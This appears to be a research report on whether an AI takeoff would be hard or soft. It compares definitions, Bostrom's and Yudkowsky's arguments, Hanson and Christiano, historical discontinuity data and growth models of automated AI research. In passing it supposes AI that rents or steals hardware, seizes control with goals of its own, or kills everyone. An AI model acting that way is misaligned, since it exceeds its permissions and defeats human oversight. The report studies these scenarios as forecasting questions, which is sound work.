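# Hard or soft AI takeoff: which is likelier, and how governance and research funding change the odds

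## What do hard and soft takeoff mean?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that matches human researchers to AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, usually called superintelligence. Most writers call a takeoff hard (or fast) if it takes months or less and soft (or slow) if it takes years or longer, though they disagree about the cutoff and even about what to time.

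The argument for expecting a takeoff goes back to a paper that the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965. Good (1966) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later retellings sometimes omit. The argument works equally well whether each generation of machines takes a week or a decade to design the next, so it doesn't establish how fast a takeoff would be.

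The speed of takeoff matters because it determines how much time people have to notice and correct faults in the new systems. In a slow takeoff, they can learn from early failures and study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do the same harm.

### The feedback loop in today's terms

Developers train a modern AI system with a program that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a very large mathematical model until the model does well on huge quantities of text, code and practice problems. Training takes compute, which means computing hardware and the calculations it carries out. Running the finished system also takes compute, as do researchers' experiments to develop the next one.

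AI can improve through more and better chips, or through software progress, which means better data, algorithms, code and working methods that get more capability out of the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that software progress alone halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about every four and a half months. At that rate, a training run that occupies 1,000 chips today would need about 160 a year from now. Software progress also produces systems that can do things no earlier system could do at any price. Models of takeoff usually combine these efficiency gains and new capabilities into one quantity, software quality, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to weigh one against the other.

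AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work that produces these advances, such as thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments, and interpreting the results. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help with this work and so help build better systems, which then help more, with or without human involvement. If this process makes AI progress accelerate dramatically, the result is an intelligence explosion, in the current sense of Good's phrase. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone drives the acceleration, while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Chan and colleagues concentrate on the software version because an improved system can join the research almost at once, while factories for new chips take years to build.

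Feedback loops are common in technology. Better chips, for example, have long helped engineers design better chips. A loop's effect depends on how much of the work of improvement passes through it. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google's search engine is therefore far from what Bostrom calls "crossover", the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work.

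### Four ways to measure a takeoff

Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Later writers measure the same interval but set different boundaries. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defines hard takeoff as taking minutes, hours or days and soft takeoff as taking many months or years, but grants that there is no precise boundary. The *AI takeoff* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, extends hard takeoff to months. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, fast means months, weeks or days and slow means years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom, soft for Sarma and fast for Cotton-Barratt and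 Ord.

*Takeoff speeds*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), uses economic growth to define slow takeoff instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by recent standards, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% recently.

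Growth in world output has rarely sped up abruptly enough to count as fast by Christiano's standard. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times that number. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records from that time are sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because by the figures in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), each doubling of world output between 1100 and 1913 took between a third and a half as long as the one before.

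Tom Davidson, who wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff by what AI can do. In a companion post on the report's main lessons, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he defines it as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by how much people earned from doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that handing a task to AI would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson concedes that there is no straightforward way to measure these percentages. Takeoff comes out longer if he counts only tasks within AI R&D, because he expects AI to take over AI research ahead of the rest of the economy. Much of that research would therefore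 already be automated when takeoff begins by the economy-wide measure.

Chan and colleagues give the most recent definition of an intelligence explosion, in which AI advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. Their definition has no starting or finishing level.

| Measure | What it compares | Hard or fast | Soft or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Minutes to days | Decades or centuries (months or years are "moderate") |
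| Christiano (2018) | Successive doublings of world output | A one-year doubling comes before any four-year doubling | A complete four-year doubling comes first |
| Davidson (2023) | Time from AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI able to do 100% | No fixed line: shorter is faster | No fixed line: longer is slower |
| Chan and colleagues (2026) | Pace of AI progress against the earlier pace | Years of advances in months or less | Not defined: progress without that compression |

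### One imagined history

These measures can disagree about the same events. Take the following history, in which every date and number is invented.

| Year | AI | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | In January AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, but few firms have reorganised to use it | 3% |
| 2031 | 30% of tasks | 3% |
| 2032 | 45% | 3% |
| 2033 | 60% | 3% |
| 2034 | 80% | 3% |
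| 2035 | In January AI reaches 100%, AI research included. By October it is superintelligent, after nine months that brought four years of advances at the 2034 pace | 5% |
| 2036 | Superintelligent AI waits on permits, factories and power stations | 10% |
| 2037 | The first large automated factories open | 20% |
| 2038 | Automated factories build more automated factories | 100% |

Bostrom's definition measures the takeoff from January to October 2035, and nine months makes it moderate. By the definition of Chan and colleagues, it is an intelligence explosion, and therefore hard, because four years of advances arrived in those nine months. Davidson's definition measures from January 2030 and gives five years, which most people would call soft, but it stops just as the fastest stretch begins. Davidson treats the step from there to superintelligence as a separate question. By Christiano's test,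 the takeoff is fast, because world output doubled in 2038 without having doubled over the previous four years, when it grew by about 43%.

If the AI systems in this scenario stay the same but output instead grows by 20% a year from 2036 to 2039 and doubles in 2040, takeoff becomes slow by Christiano's test. Four years of 20% growth multiply output by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, so a four-year doubling now comes before the one-year doubling.

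### Speed, smoothness, effects and dates

Much of the argument about takeoff confuses separate questions, most often speed and smoothness. A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend. Davidson counts one as substantial if it delivers more than ten years of progress at the previous rate on a single occasion. Progress can be very fast without any such jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. For years, many people said "slow" when they meant "smooth". The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to this because a smooth takeoff could easily arrive sooner than a discontinuous one.

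AI's capabilities and its effect on the world can also grow at different speeds. Davidson's report calls the growth of what AI can do "capabilities takeoff" and the growth of what it changes "impact takeoff". Regulation or caution could delay the use of very capable systems for decades, so a fast capabilities takeoff could come with a slow impact takeoff. The reverse could also happen if rules kept AI out of the economy until a system with goals of its own seized control. The impact would then come all at once after a gradual rise in capability. If AI does what its makers intend, Davidson weakly expects impact to lag behind capability. He guesses that it will take around three years to get from AI that could do 20% of tasks to AI that could do all of them, but about ten years for actual use to climb from 20% to over 95%. He expects slower adoption because technologies normally spread slowly,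 threatened workers resist and people hesitate to hand over decisions.

World output is also a poor gauge of capability because production needs physical inputs, such as bricks for a house, that thinking can't replace. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour with a fixed stock of equipment and fixed technology raises output only about fourfold. Output can also make gradual progress look sudden. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes AI that improves gradually but makes up so small a share of the economy that growth figures barely move until it is almost transformative, and then leap. In his note, Sarma excludes growth figures altogether, because he defines takeoff speed as how fast the systems' intelligence changes, whatever happens in the world around them. That seems right as a definition, though people who care about jobs or military power will still want measures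 of impact.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy institute RAND, separates technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to their predicting different things. In one large survey of AI researchers that it discusses, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

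Both of those dates are for when takeoff starts, which can be confused with how long it lasts. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Good's prediction was wrong, but that isn't evidence about how quickly takeoff would proceed once such a machine existed.

The start and length of a takeoff are linked. For a given difficulty of building AI that can do every cognitive task, a longer takeoff starts earlier and also ends earlier, because moderately capable systems spend years helping with the research. In a short takeoff, researchers get that help only shortly before the end. When Davidson varied his model this way, making takeoff two years shorter delayed its completion by three years.

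### The meaning used from here on

In this report, hard takeoff means that once AI can do AI research, AI progress that would have taken years at the earlier pace happens in months or less. Soft takeoff means the same progress takes years or longer, leaving time to observe and respond. Both terms refer to AI capability, and a hard takeoff can still be smooth. The older literature's takeoff of minutes to days is the extreme case of hard takeoff. The line between hard and soft is blurred, and a takeoff that packed three years of progress into fourteen months would be hard to classify. Chan and colleagues say their definition is tricky to turn into a precise test, and they leave that to future work.

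Forecasters of takeoff speed also have to state what they assume people will do. Davidson's best guess is that, "absent humanity choosing to go slower", superintelligence would follow within a year of AI that can do virtually every cognitive task as well as a professional. He thinks humanity should choose to go slower. Suppose that in February 2035 of the imagined history, governments had required each new system to pass several months of outside tests before it could work on its successor. The nine months might have become three years, with the same chips and algorithms. A company that fears a rival could also speed up takeoff by moving chips from paying customers to its automated researchers.

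How fast takeoff could go if nobody held it back is a different question from how fast it will go given what companies and governments do. One forecaster may say nine months and another three years even though they agree about the technology, because the second expects testing to slow takeoff. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They ask forecasters to say how their estimates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

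## Could one breakthrough produce a takeoff in days?

In the classic picture of a hard takeoff, researchers at a single laboratory find an idea that lets their AI improve its own design. Within days it goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, before anyone else has understood what happened. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known arguments for taking this seriously, but neither claimed that a takeoff had to be that fast. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that reaching superintelligence might take months or years, or days or seconds.

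### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom splits the question into effort and difficulty. *Superintelligence 6* gives his equation as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, optimisation power depends on how many researchers there are and how much money they have. After crossover, when the system's own work drives most of its improvement, optimisation power grows with the system's intelligence.

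In a simple model, a system does all its own research, so its optimisation power always equals its intelligence. Both start at 1, and at the initial level of recalcitrance, one unit of optimisation power adds one unit of intelligence a year. If recalcitrance stays constant, a system with an intelligence of 2 gains two units a year, and a system with an intelligence of 4 gains four. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months and reaching 1,000 after 6.9 years.

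Now suppose recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent faces a problem twice as hard. The extra effort and difficulty cancel out, and the system gains one unit of intelligence a year. It doubles after one year, quadruples after three, and reaches 1,000 after 999 years.

Even the exponential case doesn't give a takeoff in days unless recalcitrance starts out very low. At 1/365 of the value above, the climb to 1,000 takes a week. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, where the balance grows exponentially but the owner never sees a "wealth explosion".

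Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could well be low, or fall, around human level. Researchers might have everything ready except one key insight. An AI that learned to read well could absorb what humanity has written, and its owners could buy far more hardware for it. Chips that exist but aren't yet used for frontier AI are called a "compute overhang". Since optimisation power would rise at the same time, he concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one.

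The equation is true by definition, so any forecast made with it depends on the values people assign to its terms. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* objects that effort rises in many fields without explosive growth. Bostrom's argument also requires one project to grow until it contributes about as much useful input to its own work as the rest of the world does, and he gives no figures for how far away that point is.

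Brian Tomasik responds to Bostrom's arguments in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). He knows of no single advance in AI that beat earlier designs by orders of magnitude, and guesses that the most groundbreaking ones cut error rates by about half. He asks why an AI that reads like a ten-year-old would be the first to read the internet, when an earlier version that read like a six-year-old could already have done so. He was right that weaker systems would read it first. Developers trained language models on much of the internet's text years before the models could do useful research. He also correctly expected the rush of investment to begin well before human-level AI.

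Tomasik takes speed and copying more seriously, neither of which requires a new insight into intelligence. An AI with human-level ability that thought 10,000 times faster than a person might be worth 10,000 engineers, and with enough hardware it could make many copies of itself. He calls these perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to human observers, but he notes that the gain may come only once.

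### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky starts with a nuclear reactor. Each neutron in a pile of uranium can split an atom and release more neutrons, and physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons each one leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

The first man-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi's team to watch the reaction for 28 minutes and shut it down. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, as the fission fragments decayed. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of the reaction depended on how long each generation took as well as how much it added.

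Yudkowsky asks what *k* would be for intelligence, that is, how much further improvement a system can buy with each improvement it makes. He describes three possibilities:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each gain needs exponentially more work than the last, so even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AI gradually takes over more of the work, and growth gradually speeds up.
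- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above 1 and each generation is short. The AI rewrites its own software and rents or steals hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

He expects short generations because he thinks a system free to choose will prefer quick returns that it can reinvest. An investment that multiplies ability by 1.001 every hour would, compounded over a year, multiply it by a factor of more than 6,000, compared with 100 for an investment that multiplies ability by 100 in a year.

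He also expects a sharp divide, which he calls "bottleneck or breakthrough". In his view, most self-improving systems will stall without outside help because they aren't clever enough to find improvements that matter, but a system that gets past this point will improve faster and faster. He allows that some systems in between may improve themselves steadily and slowly, but he thinks this border region could be narrow and that any system in it would be moving towards an intelligence explosion.

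### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's evidence that *k* could be large comes mainly from human evolution. Humans have brains about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have been to the Moon. Natural selection got from apelike ancestors to people in about five million years through random mutation, without foresight or an understanding of brains. If intelligence had been getting rapidly harder to improve, each new step should have taken ten times as long as the last, but it didn't.

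The growth of the brain supports the same conclusion. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking using 19%. If more thinking had been worth little, evolution would have favored the saving and brains would have shrunk. They grew, so additional thinking must have been worth the energy. Yudkowsky then imagines the same curve with a self-improving AI, which would push harder on intelligence as it got smarter, whereas evolution pushed with roughly constant force.

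The comparison between humans and chimpanzees has a well-known weakness, which Yudkowsky discusses. Humans can talk and write, so knowledge accumulates across millions of people and many generations. Much of the gap between the two species may come from crossing that threshold, which can happen only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed it, since they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, as AI systems could. He grants that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. But the printing press supports his reply, since it seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, long after humans had crossed the threshold.

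Advocates of soft takeoff add that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving offspring, not for being good at technology. Technical ability appeared late, as a by-product. AI developers work on usefulness at every stage, so they should get useful systems long before superhuman ones.

The fossil record is good evidence against the fizzle, at least up to the human level, but it is much weaker evidence about speed. Yudkowsky admits that he can infer very little from it about the size of the returns, and Tomasik guesses that human evolution was itself a soft takeoff, since no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents.

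### Hanson: many small improvements

Yudkowsky had argued over much of this with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in late 2008. The book that collects them, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, made "foom" the field's nickname for an AI that rapidly improves its own capabilities.

Hanson expects AI to improve through many small advances, made across the economy and shared through trade and copying. Yudkowsky tried to state roughly this view in his "combustion" scenario, though he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it was a fair description. On this view, no single system, even one as capable as a person, contributes more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science. Hanson still expects growth to become very fast, with the world economy eventually doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could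 get far ahead of everyone else.

In a later post, which Tomasik quotes, Hanson says that in his nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one overall design do hugely better than other reasonable designs, and that getting many details right mattered more. He argues that a project could become much better at learning in general only by becoming much better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning. He also points out that computers have made engineers more productive for decades without making chips improve any faster, because chips became harder to design. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rose along with optimisation power.

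Yudkowsky replies that economic history is a poor guide. Farming, science and computers made people richer and better informed, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger or faster brain. He also distrusts Hanson's choice of precedent. Hanson extrapolates from the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from the improvement of computer chips. Because forecasters disagree about which comparison is "obvious", Yudkowsky suspects that an AI takeoff is too unlike past events for any of these comparisons to work.

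Language models provide some evidence for each side. Their progress came from many improvements, a large number of them published, as Hanson would expect. But one general method, applied with more data and compute, taught the same model to translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, so developers didn't have to master hundreds of kinds of learning separately.

### Christiano: the slightly worse version

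Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff works even if a single company does all the research. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military power as the better one. Christiano expects AI that can raise world output by perhaps 50% in a year to come before AI that can double it in a year. He thinks the gap between them will probably be years, rather than months or decades.

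The argument fails for anything that is nearly useless until it is complete. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a series that maps disagreements about the risks of AI, calls this a case of "missing gears". Its example is a computer simulation of an entire human brain. A simulation that is 99% finished presumably has far less than 99% of the brain's abilities, so the last step could bring a large jump. Tomasik doubts that general intelligence is like this, because evolution has trouble producing anything that works only when every part is in place. Partial versions should therefore be useful enough for companies to sell.

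Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in 2021. Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description of a fast takeoff as economic growth that leaps from 3% a year to 3,000% a year. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% until AI suddenly killed everyone. If he is right, growth figures would give no warning. His view is also much harder to check in advance than Christiano's, because the ordinary growth he predicts is also what Christiano predicts for the early years.

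### How often technology jumps

Past technologies provide a rough test of Christiano's argument, because they had inferior versions too. The largest study is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. Its researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump. For each one, they found a measure with historical data, such as the height of the tallest structure, and extended the earlier trend. They then calculated how many years ahead of that trend the new result arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years.

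The researchers called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result stood well outside it.

| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of more than ten years | 20 |
| Trends with a large and robust jump | 12 |
| Jumps of more than ten years | 88 |
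| Large jumps | 39 |
| Large and robust jumps | 14 |
| Events that caused the large and robust jumps | 10 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, including the first Egyptian pyramid, an enormous steamship, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and a new superconductor. The atomic bomb is the one that would best support the case for a hard takeoff if AI resembled it. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They relied on a newly discovered source of energy and on crossing a threshold, the critical mass needed for a chain reaction.

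Gradual progress can also produce a sudden jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes flew faster and further each year, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they first flew the whole way. They were then about four times as fast as the best liners. AI could similarly improve steadily at many parts of research and still produce a sudden change once it can do the whole job unaided.

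These counts are hard to turn into odds for AI. Large, robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends, but the researchers had picked trends where they suspected a jump, so they treat 32% as a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of them. If only a third of those count as large and robust, the assumption used in the survey's comparison with AI Impacts, the share falls from 24% to 8%.

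The estimate also depends on whether jumps are counted per year or by their share of progress. A trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, or about 1% in a decade, but such jumps supplied 14% of all progress on the average trend. If human-level AI is a particular point that the trend must eventually pass, 14% is closer to the relevant figure.

The two AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. AlexNet, which made neural networks famous by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. The best chess programs were never more than about four years ahead of theirs between 1984 and 2018. Grace says that two trends aren't many. Jumps well below the study's ten-year threshold could also matter a great deal in a field that moves this fast. If two years of AI progress arrived overnight, developers would lose two years they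 had expected to have to prepare.

Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

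### The record of language models

Since those studies, large language models have gone from writing passable paragraphs to doing much of a programmer's work. Progress has been fast and mostly smooth. New models have usually been recognisable improvements on older ones, and no laboratory has gone from mediocre AI to superintelligence through a single idea.

Advocates of soft takeoff count this as evidence for their view. In a 2023 version of the argument, a hard takeoff could begin when general AI systems earn anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. A soft takeoff requires revenue to climb through the whole range first. If revenue passes $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps at which a hard takeoff could have begun are ruled out, so the odds of a soft takeoff relative to a hard one should rise by a factor of 1.5.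 At $100 billion, four steps are ruled out and the factor is 3.

Advocates of hard takeoff answer that their claim was about what happens once AI can do AI research, not about what ordinary AI products would earn. One comparison is to the law of conservation of energy, which nobody faults for not predicting how quickly a radioactive element decays. Soft-takeoff advocates respond that the two questions are connected. If weaker AI transforms the world first, the takeoff is soft, so anyone who forecasts a hard takeoff must believe that something will limit what weaker AI can do.

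The hard-takeoff side was already making this defence in 2013, when Yudkowsky measured takeoff from the point when an AI begins a run of self-improvement that doesn't level off, which no AI had done. His "bottleneck or breakthrough" prediction has fared less well. Today's systems do part of their developers' research, and that part has grown over several years, so they seem to belong in the border region that he thought could be narrow. One supporter of the hard-takeoff view admitted mild surprise at how smooth progress had been, but still offered a two-to-one bet that Christiano's main predictions would fail.

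The soft-takeoff view would already have been wrong if a small team had built a system far better than everyone else's, with no slightly worse version before it. It could still be wrong if world output doubles in a single year without first doubling over four years. The past decade was less of a test for the hard-takeoff view. That view would be wrong if AI took over nearly all AI research and progress then continued for years at about the old pace, or if world output doubled over four years before it first doubled in one.

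### A smooth loop can still be fast

The smooth record counts mainly against a sudden insight on the way to human-level AI, which is only one route to a hard takeoff. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats a jump around human level and an intelligence explosion as separate questions, and sorts the main participants by their answers:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump around human-level AI, without self-improvement | Yes | No | No |
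| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No |
| World economy | Accelerates with no significant doublings on the way | Accelerates, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months |
| Many AI systems of similar power | No | Yes | Yes |

Christiano, the best-known advocate of a "slow" takeoff, agrees with Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion but rejects the idea of a sudden jump in capability. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual explosion in which each system is only somewhat better than the one before, but arrives sooner because AI does more of the research.

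The neutron count in Fermi's reactor rose just as smoothly. It would have risen smoothly even if it had doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for the experimenters to react. The disagreement is therefore about the feedback loop: how much each generation of AI adds to the research, how long the next one takes, and how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

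## When would AI that improves AI speed up instead of petering out?

Better AI software raises optimisation power in Bostrom's equation, because the same chips can do more research, but it also raises recalcitrance, because the remaining discoveries tend to be harder. Progress accelerates if optimisation power rises faster than recalcitrance. Most recent forecasts compare the two with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth.

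### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is software quality, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. *E* is effective research labour, counted in human researchers. The two exponents describe diminishing returns:

- λ (lambda) measures the gain from more labour at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
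- β (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth each time software quality doubles.

As long as people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Suppose λ and β are both 1, a company's staff stays the same size, and its software quality takes a year to double. The next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. To keep doubling software quality every year, the company has to double its staff every year.

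Full automation removes the need to hire. If engineers find a way to run an AI researcher on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many, so doubling *A* doubles *E*. Better software can also make each AI researcher more capable instead of adding more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency then makes the workforce worth twice as many researchers, though they call this assumption "potentially questionable". If it holds, *E* is proportional to *A* in both cases.

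Each doubling of software quality now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, software quality keeps doubling at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The ratio r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling that effort doubles software quality twice, which gives four times as many automated researchers. If r is 0.5, it gives only about 1.4 times as many, too few to sustain the pace of progress.

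Some papers define r differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses it for 1 + λ − β, the power of *A* in the equation after automation. Both this quantity and λ/β exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, so the condition for acceleration is the same, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.05.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that r could plausibly be high enough for software progress to keep accelerating even if the amount of hardware stopped growing when AI took over the research.

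### Seventeen months or nine years

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These values are averages of the central estimates for three fields of AI research in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI. λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

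They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent pace of software progress. The growth rate has to rise tenfold, which takes about 8.5 doublings, and they round this up to nine:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A modest change in the exponents gives a very different future. The table compares the example with a case where λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0. Chan and colleagues don't calculate this second case. It applies their formula to values chosen for contrast.

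| Doubling | Software quality afterwards | Months it takes if r = 1.39 | Total months | Months it takes if r = 0.7 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times today's | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 8 times | 2.6 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| 5th | 32 times | 1.5 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| 7th | 128 times | 0.9 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 64.0 |
| 9th | 512 times | 0.5 | 17.2 | 23.8 | 107.0 |

With r at 0.7, the nine doublings take about nine years, and progress slows to less than a sixth of its original pace. The software still becomes 512 times as good, so "petering out" doesn't mean AI stops improving.

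The 17-month estimate is less certain than r alone suggests, because the rate of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to thin data, though they hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate. If r stayed at 1.39, the same formula would give about 23 months for the tenfold speed-up with a λ of 1, and about three years with a λ of 0.6.

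The example also can't continue for long. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) solves the equation exactly and finds that software quality becomes infinite after 19 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling. Nobody in this debate expects that. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical limits, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers there are. An equation of this kind has misled people before. In 1960, three researchers fitted one to two thousand years of world population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

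AI progress can keep accelerating without becoming infinite. Ord gives the example of a system that improves at a rate of A × log(A), where A is its current capability. Its capability eventually outgrows any exponential but remains finite at every date.

Li and colleagues also replace smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Progress still explodes only if r is above 1, but the date becomes uncertain even when every setting in the model is known. Relative to the time remaining, that uncertainty is no smaller for a forecaster close to the explosion than for one at the start. They stress that their dates aren't forecasts of AI development.

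### How Ho and Whitfill estimated r

To estimate r, researchers need to know how much work went into AI software and how much the software improved. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system through trial and reward) and language models. They measured improvement by how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen. They measured the amount of research by counting published papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work.

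The data included only an average rate of improvement for each field, not a year-by-year record. The estimates therefore come from a Bayesian method, which starts with a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

The 90% credible interval for language models, the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability, ran from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would slow down.

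Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. If software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They collected figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.1, which means it roughly tripled every year, while spending on compute grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They weighted compute at about two-thirds, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending. Inputs therefore grew at about 1.15, so r was about 0.96, just below the threshold.

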